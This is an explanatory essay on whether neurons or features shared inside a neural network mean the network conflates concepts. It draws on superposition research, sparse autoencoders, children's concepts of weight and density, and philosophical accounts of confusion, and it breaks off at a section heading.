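# Does shared internal representation mean that a model conflates the concepts it shares?

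## The question and the background it needs

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. They consist of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to the input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these programs, would like each neuron to stand for one thing that a person could name, but often a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network from Google, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,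 HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text.

A network with such a neuron might treat cats and cars as one thing, or it might distinguish them and use the same neuron for both at different times.

The answer matters to anyone trying to learn what an AI system knows by translating its internals into human terms, which is one approach to what researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Someone who mistakes shared representation for conflation will conclude that the system lacks a distinction it has, and someone who overlooks real conflation will credit the system with a distinction it lacks.

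### Layers, activations and directions

A network receives an image as a list of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. A layer is a group of neurons that work at the same stage of processing. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the last layer's answers get closer to the right ones, without anyone deciding what each neuron should respond to.

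Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* describes each layer of such a network as a bottleneck, because its activations fully determine everything that comes after. So if two photographs produce exactly the same activations in some layer, no later layer can tell them apart, whatever its weights, though a later layer might if the activations differ even slightly.

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a network carries information about its input. In a layer with only two neurons, each input can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first neuron's activation as the distance east and the second's as the distance north. Suppose that dogs' heads push the point along an arrow that runs 0.8 units east for every 0.6 units north. An input with activations 4 and 3 then lies 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 units along that arrow, and 5 is the strength of "dog's head" in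 that input. The arrow is an example of a direction, which is a line in the space of a layer's activity along which one can measure how strongly something is present. A single neuron is the special case in which the arrow points due east or due north. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the space has that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a dog's head". Much of interpretability rests on the assumption that features correspond to directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this the linear representation hypothesis. They pair it with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. If that is right, any one neuron lies partly along many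 feature directions, so it could respond to both cats and cars without the network having a concept of "cat or car".

### Sparse autoencoders

To find these directions, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which has two layers of its own. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises the total size of the numbers in the list, so that for any given input nearly all of them end up at zero. That is the "sparse" part. In symbols, if x stands for the activations, the autoencoder learns an approximation of the form

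x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that direction in the input at hand. A researcher then collects the inputs for which a particular f is large and tries to name what they have in common.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity, and the largest had 131,072 directions, or 256 for every neuron. Templeton and colleagues later applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, with up to about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Some directions were easy to name, such as one that responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

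A sparse autoencoder can split a mixed neuron into parts that make sense to people, but it is a much worse guide to everything a network represents. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 65% of the directions never became active across a sample of ten million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues say their set of features is incomplete. The rebuilt activations also lose a lot of information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, the interpretability researcher estimated that replacing a language model's real activations with ones rebuilt by the autoencoders of the time usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* argues that a long list of separate directions also misses the larger geometry of the activity.

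Even if the reconstruction were perfect, a sufficiently powerful method of analysis might recover features from the cat and car neuron that the network itself cannot access. Bricken and colleagues worried about this, and they preferred sparse autoencoders partly because these resemble a language model's own layers and so should have roughly the same power to separate features. This precaution is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the model uses every separation the autoencoder finds. Bricken and colleagues also take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

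### Dog heads and car fronts

A system's ontology is the set of things and distinctions it uses to model the world. A thermostat's ontology, if it has one, contains "too cold" and "warm enough" but not the colour of the wallpaper. A large network's ontology is harder to write down, and it need not match any single list of directions in its activation space. One part of a language model might use some activations to determine an animal's size and furriness, while another part uses the same activations to determine which animal it is.

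In 2022, several researchers on the discussion forum LessWrong argued about what a shared feature implies for a network's ontology. They were commenting on a post that proposed rotating the parameters of a small network, in the hope of finding axes along which its workings would look simpler. One commenter imagined a network whose training pictures never show a dog's head and the front of a car together. Such a network might get a perfect score using a single feature for both. The commenter argued that dog heads and car fronts would then be "the same thing" to the AI, because it never needed to learn to distinguish them, and predicted that the network would fail on pictures in which the two appear together.

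Tom Lieberum, a research engineer at DeepMind, disagreed. If two features have to pass through a single number, a later layer with suitable weights can rebuild both almost perfectly, as long as they never occur together. The layer can recover which feature was present, so the two are different in the model's ontology even though they are stored in the same number.

The first commenter did not see how this could work. If the number goes up with the amount of dog's head or car front in the picture, a high value doesn't show which of the two was there, and later layers can't distinguish them unless some other feature carries the information. That is correct, and it is the bottleneck point again. But dog heads could instead push the number far below zero and car fronts push it far above. In response, the first commenter revised the claim to say that the AI would have a concept for which humans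 have no short description, something like "dog heads or car fronts".

Little seems to remain of the original claim after that. If later layers map one end of the scale to the answer "dog" and the other end to the answer "car", we can call the scale one concept, but that gives no reason to suspect that the network confuses dogs with cars. A thermometer also measures hot and cold on one scale, and this doesn't suggest that anyone confuses them. The original scenario also overlooks that a network can merge dogs and cars and still get a perfect score only if its task never rewards telling them apart. If the task does reward it, a perfect score implies that the network preserves the distinction somewhere.

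The network probably will fail on pictures that contain both a dog and a car, as predicted, but that failure would not decide between the two positions. Lieberum's example works only when the two features don't occur together. When they do, one number has to represent both, and the reconstruction fails. A network that has merged the two concepts could therefore fail on these pictures, but so could one that distinguishes them and represents both with one number. Pictures that contain only a dog or only a car are better evidence.

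The commenters came to agree on some points. The first said that such a network is fitted to the kind of data it was trained on and limited in how far it can generalise beyond that, rather than confused. Lieberum agreed, and added that some features are mutually exclusive by nature. For example, a token either is or is not the first piece of a longer word, and it is unclear what data "outside" that pattern would look like. Sharing storage between such features therefore carries little risk. The commenters still disagreed about more capable systems. The first expected general intelligence to require concepts that combine freely, since people mostly see cars on roads but can work out how to bring one to the moon and drive it across lunar dust. The opposing view was that the number of useful features may always exceed the room available, in which case superposition would persist at any level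 of ability. Lieberum knew of no work that had found superposition in exactly the form of the two-ended code in a network of practical use.

### Four causes of overlap

Overlap is any measured similarity between the representations of two concepts, whatever its cause. For example, one neuron may respond to both concepts, or the directions that represent them may have a narrow angle between them. Overlap can have at least four different causes.

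Lieberum had economical storage in mind. In this case, the network has limited room, the two concepts seldom appear together, and later layers can still distinguish which one was present.

The two concepts may also have something in common. A cat's face and the front of a car both have a pair of round, shiny things set symmetrically above a horizontal opening, and a neuron that detected this arrangement would correctly respond to both. This is only a guess about the neuron in Inception v1, and it does not explain the response to cat legs well. An observer may judge two concepts unrelated because they don't know the property the concepts share. In the discussion under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a commenter imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system. Entropy rises when the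 system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Not knowing what connects the two cases, the researcher concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

Sometimes two concepts are the same thing under different labels, and their representations should overlap completely. Many of the directions that Templeton and colleagues found respond to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. A model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge the same way in English and Japanese isn't confusing two things. Other directions are less clear-cut. Some respond both to code with a security flaw and to abstract discussion of security flaws. These share a topic, but a programmer would want a model to distinguish them.

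The remaining cause is conflation, in which the system treats two concepts as one when it should apply them separately. This can happen even when training has worked as intended. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent. Its input always has one of four features, A, B, C or D, equally often, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model gets A right every time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The neuron sends the same signal for A as for B, and nothing after it can recover the difference, so this is not superposition. A researcher who only recorded which inputs make it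 fire would see a response to two unrelated things, as with the cat and car neuron.

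## What it means for a model to conflate two concepts

In the model with a single neuron, A and B have clearly become one thing, because nothing else in the model could distinguish them. We can't see this so easily in a large network, so we need a criterion for when two concepts inside it are really one. Developmental psychologists have worked out such a criterion for children, whose representations they can't see at all.

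Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, asked how to tell when children merge concepts that adults keep apart. They call a merged concept undifferentiated, meaning that it combines parts that will later belong to two concepts. In their view nobody can recognise such a concept by examining it alone. One has to look at what it does in the child's theory, by which they mean the child's connected beliefs about some part of the world. Two parts belong to a single undifferentiated concept if

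- there is no recognisable context in which the child applies them separately and systematically;
- there are some contexts in which the child applies both, unsystematically, to the same phenomenon;
- the child never connects either part separately with other concepts;
- the child has no explicit beliefs about how the parts are related.

Adults, for instance, connect weight with whether a shelf will hold and density with whether an object will float, and they know that a big log can outweigh a small piece of lead. A child who had merged weight with density would neither make these separate connections nor know how the two combine. Most of the conditions require that something never happen, so no single task can establish them. A researcher can only vary the tasks and look for exceptions.

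### Size, weight and density

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder reported that some young children think popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. When asked to make a clay ball as heavy as a wax ball, children made one of the same size. These children may have a single concept, something like bigness, where adults have size and weight. Smith and colleagues pointed out that children would give the same answers if they had no concept of weight and fell back on size, or if they had both concepts and believed that bigger things are heavier. Piaget and Inhelder sometimes described the children as having one global concept and sometimes as thinking that weight is proportional to volume. These descriptions are incompatible, because a child needs two concepts to think one is proportional to the other.

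Smith and colleagues gave 78 children aged three to nine several tasks to separate the possibilities. The children held each of eight cubes and predicted, in one task, whether it would fit inside a box and, in another, whether it would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse on a toy alligator. Half of the cubes were either small and heavy or large and light, and a child with a merged concept of size and weight should do worse on those. The children also held pairs of cylinders and said whether one was larger, or heavier, than the other.

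The children had little trouble with size, making 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. Weight was harder, but on the bridge task they made errors less often on cubes whose size and weight conflicted (10%) than on the others (14%). More than half of the errors concerned two cubes, the one that felt heaviest among the light cubes and the one that felt lightest among the heavy cubes, which suggests that the children were unsure which cubes counted as heavy. No child let size affect judgments of weight, or weight affect judgments of size, across all four tasks.

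Yet the same children repeated the mistake with the clay and the wax. When they had to pick which of three pieces of aluminium weighed as much as a piece of steel, or the reverse, those aged three to seven chose the piece of the same size more often than chance. So this mistake can't show that a child has merged size with weight. The children probably relied on a rough belief that big things are heavy when they had nothing better. When the researchers first asked them to compare clay with wax, 78% wanted to lift the pieces before answering.

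The results for weight and density were different. The researchers used "density" to mean only heaviness for size. After practice with pieces of steel and aluminium, each child sorted ten blocks, all covered in yellow paper, into a steel family and an aluminium family. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium block weighed 300 grams, so a child who judged by weight alone would tend to put both in the wrong family. In a second task, the child held a steel block and an aluminium block and said which was steel. In a third, the child held two uncovered cylinders and said whether one was made of a heavier kind of stuff.

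At ages three and four, 61% of the children sorted the blocks purely by weight. At five to seven, the commonest pattern was a mixture: the child allowed for size with some blocks and not with others, in a way that no single dividing line between heavy and light could explain. Over the three density tasks together, the children fell into these groups:

| Age | Children | No sign of density, or no clear pattern | Weight and density merged | Density distinct from weight |
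|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Smith and colleagues describe children as progressing from a concept of weight alone to a merged concept, and then to two separate concepts. The counts don't fit this progression neatly, because half of the youngest children already showed the merged pattern. The researchers compared children of different ages and did not follow any one child over time.

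It is unclear whether the children in the "merged" column have one concept. They used both senses of "heavy" to answer the same question, what a block was made of. They were more likely to allow for size if they had recently handled a block of similar size made of the other metal. Among the difficult blocks, the ones they sorted correctly came an average of 1.8 places after such a block, and the ones they got wrong came 3.1 places after. This fits a merged concept, but it also fits a child who fully understands density and finds the comparison hard to make by feel.

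The better evidence is that density also affected judgements of weight, where the child had nothing to correct for. Eleven children showed this pattern when asked which cylinder was heavier. Eight of them were in the merged group, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. These numbers are small, and there are other explanations of the basic mistake. Kloos et al. (2010) attribute it to competition between the constraints of the task.

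So the same wrong answer can have three causes. A three-year-old who calls a heavy aluminium block steel may have no notion of density, while a six-year-old who does so may have merged density with weight. A child who matches clay to wax by size has two concepts and a mistaken belief about how they are related. Scoring only the errors would put all three children in one group.

### Heat and temperature

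Smith and colleagues took their model of merged concepts from Wiser and Carey's historical study of the origins of thermal physics. In the 17th century, the experimenters of the Florentine Academy, who were the first to use the thermometer systematically, had a single thermal concept that covered both what makes a liquid boil and how hot a thing feels. In the 18th century, the chemist Joseph Black divided it into heat, which is an amount, and temperature, which is an intensity.

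Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, accused earlier writers of confounding quantity of heat with temperature. Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek had noticed that a thermometer gives the same reading in every object left long enough in one room. They inferred that equal volumes of gold, air and feathers contain equal quantities of heat. Black answered with an experiment on mixing. Mixing equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees gives a temperature of 125 degrees, but replacing the warmer water with mercury at 150 gives only 120. The mercury loses as much heat as the water gains, yet it cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by 20, so equal quantities of heat don't always produce equal changes in temperature.

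Melting ice also shows the difference between heat and temperature. Black put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 degrees Fahrenheit and got water at the freezing point. The warm water had cooled by 144 degrees, and the heat it lost had melted the ice without making it any warmer.

Black's accusation doesn't settle whether Boerhaave had only one concept. Boerhaave may have had two and falsely believed that equal readings mean equal heat, just as a child can have separate concepts of size and weight and falsely believe that bigger things are heavier. Wiser and Carey based their argument about the Florentines on the range of things the academicians tried to explain, not on a single inference like this. They found that the academicians never used the two parts of their thermal concept separately to explain anything. The Florentines had no separate laws for the two parts and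 stated no relation between them. Black, by contrast, explained how much it takes to melt snow in terms of heat and the point at which water freezes in terms of temperature, and he had laws that connected the two.

The Florentines had one concept, even though we can list its parts, because their theory used those parts as a unit. If we said instead that they had two concepts from the start and later learned more about each, nothing in their physics would correspond to having two.

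The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn held that an undifferentiated concept is not itself confused. It is as definite as any other concept and works well enough inside its theory, but confusion arises when people apply it to situations in which the properties it merges do not go together. Piaget, by contrast, had thought of children's early concepts as diffuse wholes, different in kind from those of adults. In a young child's life, steel things are nearly always heavy and Styrofoam things are always light, so a merged concept of weight and density seldom causes trouble. "Heavy" always involves some comparison, such as heavy for a child or heavy for a telephone, and "heavy for its size" looks like one more of these.

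If Kuhn is right, a merged concept in a network could be a strong, clean direction that a sparse autoencoder finds easily, and we have no reason to expect it to look blurred or noisy.

Merging two concepts is not always a mistake. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, mentions that Galileo divided speed into average and instantaneous velocity, but also combined Aristotle's natural and violent motion into a single concept of motion. We don't say that Galileo conflated natural with violent motion, because physics turned out not to need the distinction. But young children have a concept of "not alive" that covers the dead, the inanimate, the unreal and the nonexistent, and these do need to be separated.

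### Two ants called Charley

Philosophers have mostly studied confusion about individuals. In the standard example, from Joseph Camp, Fred owns an ant colony that contains two big ants, but he thinks they are one ant and calls it Charley. Camp (2002) denies that Fred falsely believes Ant A to be Ant B. Ruth Millikan also rejects this kind of description, using the example of someone who takes a pair of twins for one person. To believe that Ant A is Ant B, Fred would need a separate idea of each ant, and he has only the idea of Charley. This matches the condition that a child with a merged concept has no beliefs about how its parts are related.

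Unnsteinsson (2016) defends the natural description in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*. He argues that someone describing Fred can use separate names for the ants to attribute an implicit false belief to Fred, without settling what "Charley" refers to. Goodman replies in *Confusion and explanation* that such beliefs don't explain how a confused person draws inferences. This is a serious shortcoming, because the inferences are what anyone can observe. For example, if Fred sees Ant A carrying a leaf and Ant B missing a leg, he concludes that some ant with a missing leg can carry leaves.

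MacFarlane's *The Logic of Confusion* describes confusion in terms of file folders, and the picture applies easily to networks. Fred mistakes two ants for one and keeps information about both in a single folder. Someone who is merely careless has two folders and puts papers in the wrong one. Interference in a network with superposition resembles this misfiling, because two features have their own directions and one adds some error to the reading of the other. Cleaner reading could reduce that error, but it would not help Fred, because his folder keeps no record of which ant each paper is about.

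Landrum (2022), in *Coordination, Content, and Conflation*, uses "conflation" for reasoning with two representations as if they were about the same thing. For example, you see a borzoi in the park one day and a different borzoi the next, form a representation of each, and presume that they are the same dog. Landrum acknowledges that others use the word for a single representation with two contents, as in Fred's case. Networks could have either problem. Two concepts could produce clearly different activity while everything downstream treats the two patterns as interchangeable, so the absence of overlap does not rule out conflation.

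According to Camp, Fred's claims about Charley are neither true nor false, although his reasoning can be valid. Radulescu (2026) similarly accepts that when a daughter took two teddy bears for one called Bill, the name failed to refer, though it wasn't useless. To evaluate Fred's claims, Camp imagines two authorities, one who takes "Charley" to mean Ant A and one who takes it to mean Ant B. Both would accept "Charley is an ant", but they might disagree about "Charley is in the left-hand tunnel". Such disagreements show where the merger matters, as the small, heavy cubes did in the study of children.

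Camp and MacFarlane disagree about what kind of claim "Fred is confused" is. Camp thinks that someone who calls Fred confused is taking a position on how to judge his arguments, not describing his mind. MacFarlane replies that calling someone dyslexic describes how their mind works, even though dyslexia, like confusion, isn't a false belief. The dispute matters for interpretability because, on Camp's view, examining a network's internals could not by itself establish that the network conflates two things.

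Hartry Field considered a related problem about properties in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Physicists after Einstein can distinguish an object's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which grows with its speed. Newtonians held both that mass doesn't depend on the observer, which is true of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's view is that there is no fact about which one the Newtonians meant, and that their word partially referred to both. Camp's *Précis of Confusion* (2007) describes Field's remedy as supervaluation, on which a sentence counts as true if it is true under every candidate meaning of the word, and false if it is false under every one.

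Kuhn would not have accepted this translation. In a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*, he insists that Newtonian mass is a different concept from Einstein's, even at low speeds where both can be measured in the same way. Still, nobody noticed a problem for two centuries because the numerical difference is tiny at low speeds. At the Earth's orbital speed, relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by about five parts in a billion, and it reaches twice the rest mass only at 87% of the speed of light.

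### A working definition for networks

These cases suggest a definition. A network conflates two concepts, over a given range of contexts, if it responds to both and no part of its reasoning applies them separately where they should differ. "Reasoning" here means whatever the network computes between input and output. A network that lacks one of the concepts, as some of the three-year-olds seem to have lacked the concept of density, does not conflate them, because it does not respond to both.

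A network applies two concepts separately only if the differences in its activity for them lead to systematic differences in what it concludes. Different activity alone is not enough, because pictures of cats and cars consist of different pixels, so activity in the early layers will nearly always differ in some way.

A language model would conflate heat and temperature if no kind of question, whether about thermometers, melting ice or fuel bills, reliably led it to use one concept and not the other. Its answers to a single kind of question would sometimes depend on the amount of heat and sometimes on the temperature, much as a model might treat numerals sometimes as quantities and sometimes as strings of characters. It would draw the same conclusions from "this block gained heat" as from "this block got hotter". It also couldn't use facts about how the two are related, such as the fact that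 a warm bath holds more heat than a cup of boiling water.

Suppose a model answers that a lump of ice gets warmer as it melts. It may have merged heat with temperature, or it may have two concepts and a false belief that adding heat always raises the temperature. If it has two concepts, including a thermometer reading in the question should help, because the model can represent temperature separately from heat. The children who asked to lift the clay and the wax were in this position. If the model has merged the concepts, it may treat the reading only as more evidence that the ice "has heat". This test is useful but not decisive, because a model with both concepts may still fail to use the reading.

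The range of contexts matters because a merger can be harmless in one range and serious in another. Newtonian mass worked well at the speeds people could measure. Similarly, merging dogs' heads with car fronts may do no harm until someone uses the network to count cars. One could, however, redescribe any merged concept in a network as a correct concept of "A or B". Philosophers discuss a version of this problem, and Landrum, using an example from Jerry Fodor, asks why someone who takes a horse for a cow on a dark night is making a mistake about a horse and not correctly using the concept "cow or horse". The definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether A and B call for different treatment, whatever we call the merged concept.

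The word "should" also shows what Camp and MacFarlane each get right. Researchers can investigate which concepts a network applies separately, because that is a fact about how it works. Whether it ought to apply them separately depends on a standard from outside the network, such as its task or the truth about the world. The human list of concepts is not a safe standard, as the example of Galileo and natural motion shows. A researcher who finds that a network has merged two human concepts should ask whether the difference between them matters before calling the merger a mistake.

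Conflation comes in degrees. Suppose a network answers 100 two-choice questions that depend on telling A from B. A network that has fully merged the two would get about 50 right by guessing, and one that always keeps them apart would get 100. A score of 75 could mean that the network separates them perfectly in half of the contexts and guesses in the rest, or that a weak signal helps a little in every context. The network would be easier to trust in the first case, provided that someone worked out in which contexts it separates them.

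Two concepts can also be distinct in one layer and merged in a later one. A network that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles may have different activity for cats and dogs in its early layers but the same activity for both near the end, which is fine for that task. If someone attached a new final layer to tell cats from dogs, the same activity would be conflation. It is therefore best to state the layer at which a network merges two concepts and the task the network is used for.

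### When no later layer can tell the difference

Because each layer is a bottleneck, a researcher can sometimes prove that later layers have lost a distinction. Let h(x) stand for all the activations in some layer when the network receives the input x, and let g stand for everything that the network computes after that layer. The output is then g(h(x)). If two inputs x and y produce exactly the same activations, so that h(x) = h(y), it follows that

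g(h(x)) = g(h(y)).

Training the later layers further would not help, although changing the earlier layers might.

Comparing two concepts, rather than two inputs, requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that one contains A where the other contains B. If the two inputs in every pair within some range produce identical activity in a layer, no later layer can treat A and B differently in that range. When the two inputs in a pair require different answers, the network must get at least one wrong. However, different activity in a layer doesn't show that the network treats A and B differently, because later layers may ignore the difference.

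The activity must match everywhere, including in any connections that bypass the layer. In most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total carried forward from earlier layers, so two inputs could produce identical activity in a layer's neurons while their running totals still differed. Nearly identical activity isn't enough either, because a later layer can amplify a small difference. If it multiplies a gap of 0.001 by 1,000, the gap becomes 1, although rounding limits how small a gap a network can use.

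Language models add a complication because they keep a separate list of activations for each token in the text. A mechanism called attention lets each layer bring in information from other positions, which in most of these models means earlier ones. Suppose that each word in "river bank" and "savings bank" is a single token. Before the first layer, the activity at "bank" depends only on the word and its place in the text, so it is the same in both phrases. A researcher who looked only there might conclude that the model can't distinguish the two kinds of bank, even though the information needed to distinguish them is available at the preceding position. Attention in the first layer can bring that information in, and the activity at "bank" can then differ.

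Even if a layer's activity matches at every position in two prompts, the model may still distinguish between them later in its answer. For example, two prompts of the same length might produce identical activity throughout layer 10 but different activity in layer 5. The model must then give the same probabilities for the next token after both prompts. When it adds the same token to each, it processes that token from the bottom layer up, and layer 6 can read the prompt's activity from layer 5, which still differs. The new token's activity in layer 10 may therefore differ between the two texts, and the model can continue them differently. To prove that a distinction stays lost throughout an answer, a researcher would have to compare the layer's activity at every position, including those of the tokens the model has written.

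## How distinct concepts can share the same neurons

A layer can keep two concepts apart even when each of its neurons responds to both, as long as the neurons together respond differently to each concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a picture contains "cat" with strength a and "car" with strength b. If one neuron's activation is (a − b)/√2 and the other's is (a + b)/√2, both neurons depend on cats and on cars. But both strengths can be recovered exactly: the sum of the two activations divided by √2 is a, and the second activation minus the first, divided by √2, is b.

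Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition. The code is the ordinary one, with a neuron for each feature, rotated by 45 degrees. The directions for "cat" and "car" remain perpendicular, so their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is zero, and reading one feature is unaffected by the other. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets such rotated codes aside as a trivial case, because rotating the directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged.

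Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows with theory and experiments that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that the mixture can survive training even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature. In other cases, the mixture is part of the calculation. A network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and some of its neurons will then respond to x + y. These neurons fire when either number is large, even though the layer has only two quantities to represent. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) investigates another possible cause, which is that a neuron may respond to both river banks and savings banks only because the word is the same.

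A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several distinct features, even when the network has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, and even weaker evidence that it has merged those features.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with m neurons has room for at most m perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose there are d features with strengths f₁, f₂, …, f_d, and that each has a direction w₁, w₂, …, w_d of length 1. The layer's activity is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

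h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, or h = Wf for short,

where W is the table that has the directions as its columns. To read feature i, a later layer can take the inner product of h with wᵢ. The result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The first term is the correct reading, and the other terms are interference. If the directions for "cat" and "car" have an inner product of 0.1, then "car" active at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the reading for "cat".

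The overlaps can be small even in a crowded layer. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower limit, the Welch bound, on the largest overlap between any two of the d directions:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this comes to 0.03, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Randomly chosen directions do nearly as well on average, with a typical overlap of about 0.032.

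The harm done by an overlap of 0.03 depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose all the overlaps are this size and are equally likely to be positive or negative. If ten other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 0.03 × √10, or 0.1. If all 9,999 other features are active, the typical error is about 3, which is three times as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works best with sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

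A later layer can remove much of the remaining error with a nonlinear filter. It subtracts a small constant from each reading and then applies ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. With a constant of 0.3, a stray reading of 0.1 becomes zero, while a reading of 1.1 from a feature that is present becomes 0.8. The filter also shrinks real signals and removes very weak ones. The network can correct the shrinkage with larger weights, but it can't recover a feature that the filter has removed.

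A group of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons if some combinations of features never occur. Olah explains this with neurons that are either on or off. Ten such neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Ten features that combine freely use all of them, because each combination needs its own pattern. If exactly one feature is present at a time, the same neurons could distinguish 1,024 features. If at most two are present at a time, they could distinguish up to 44, since 44 features give 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 combinations and 45 would give 1,036. These limits come only from counting patterns, and they don't guarantee that a later layer could read the features easily.

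Olah's most compressed example, which comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, uses four on-off neurons to represent sixteen coloured shapes, with one pattern for each combination of colour and shape. The code identifies any single object perfectly, but it can't represent two at once. If a red circle has the pattern 0011 and a blue square has 0101, and each neuron fires when either object activates it, the two together produce 0111, which already represents a different coloured shape. This doesn't mean that the network confuses red circles with blue squares, since each has its own pattern when it appears alone.

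### What training produces

Before 2022, the idea that neural networks store features this way was mostly a conjecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested it on networks small enough to inspect completely. They used artificial features whose true values they knew. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features into h = Wf, then estimated each one by reading h along the same direction used to store it, adding a constant and applying a ReLU. Training penalised squared errors, with a heavier penalty for features the researchers had marked as important.

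One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions. Without a ReLU, the network always represented only the five most important features. With a ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, the network with the ReLU began to represent more than five, starting with the less important ones, which it placed in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When only one feature in a pair is present, it pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU removes this error completely by setting the reading to zero.

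With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the networks arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, and in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra at other levels. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their model but expected superposition itself to occur in larger networks too.

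"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network could compute with features that share neurons. The network received 100 features, each positive or negative, and had to output their absolute values using 40 neurons. Separate circuits would have needed two neurons per feature, or 200 in all. When the features were sparse, the network learned an approximate solution in which neurons served several features. Sharing neurons therefore did not stop it from giving a separate answer for each feature.

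According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), when features are independent, equally common and rarely active, the best arrangement in a model of this kind always involves superposition, because the interference from a few additional features does less harm than leaving them out. The tendency to superpose therefore isn't an accident of training.

For real language models, the evidence is less direct because nobody has a list of the true features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated tokens as features and examined four families of open models. These models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so overlap is unavoidable. The researchers found strong superposition, with the average squared overlap inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as a toy model predicts. Shi and colleagues point out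 that these measurements concern the part of the model that turns activity into predictions of the next token. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about how earlier layers store more abstract concepts.

Elhage and colleagues had defined superposition by a count, as having more features than dimensions. A count doesn't show whether anything can recover the features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition with two separate conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

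- each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set;
- a single decoder, meaning any function that takes h and returns estimates of the features, recovers every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy.

They measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always outputs the feature's average value scores 0. If a linear decoder (one that only adds up weighted activations and a constant) is accurate enough, the feature is in linear superposition. If only a more complicated decoder is accurate enough, the feature is in nonlinear superposition.

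The rotated code for cats and cars fails the first condition because its directions don't overlap. A code that gives two features exactly the same direction can meet the first condition but fail the second. Only the second condition is relevant to whether a model conflates concepts, and the size of an overlap doesn't determine whether that condition is met.

### Three features in a plane

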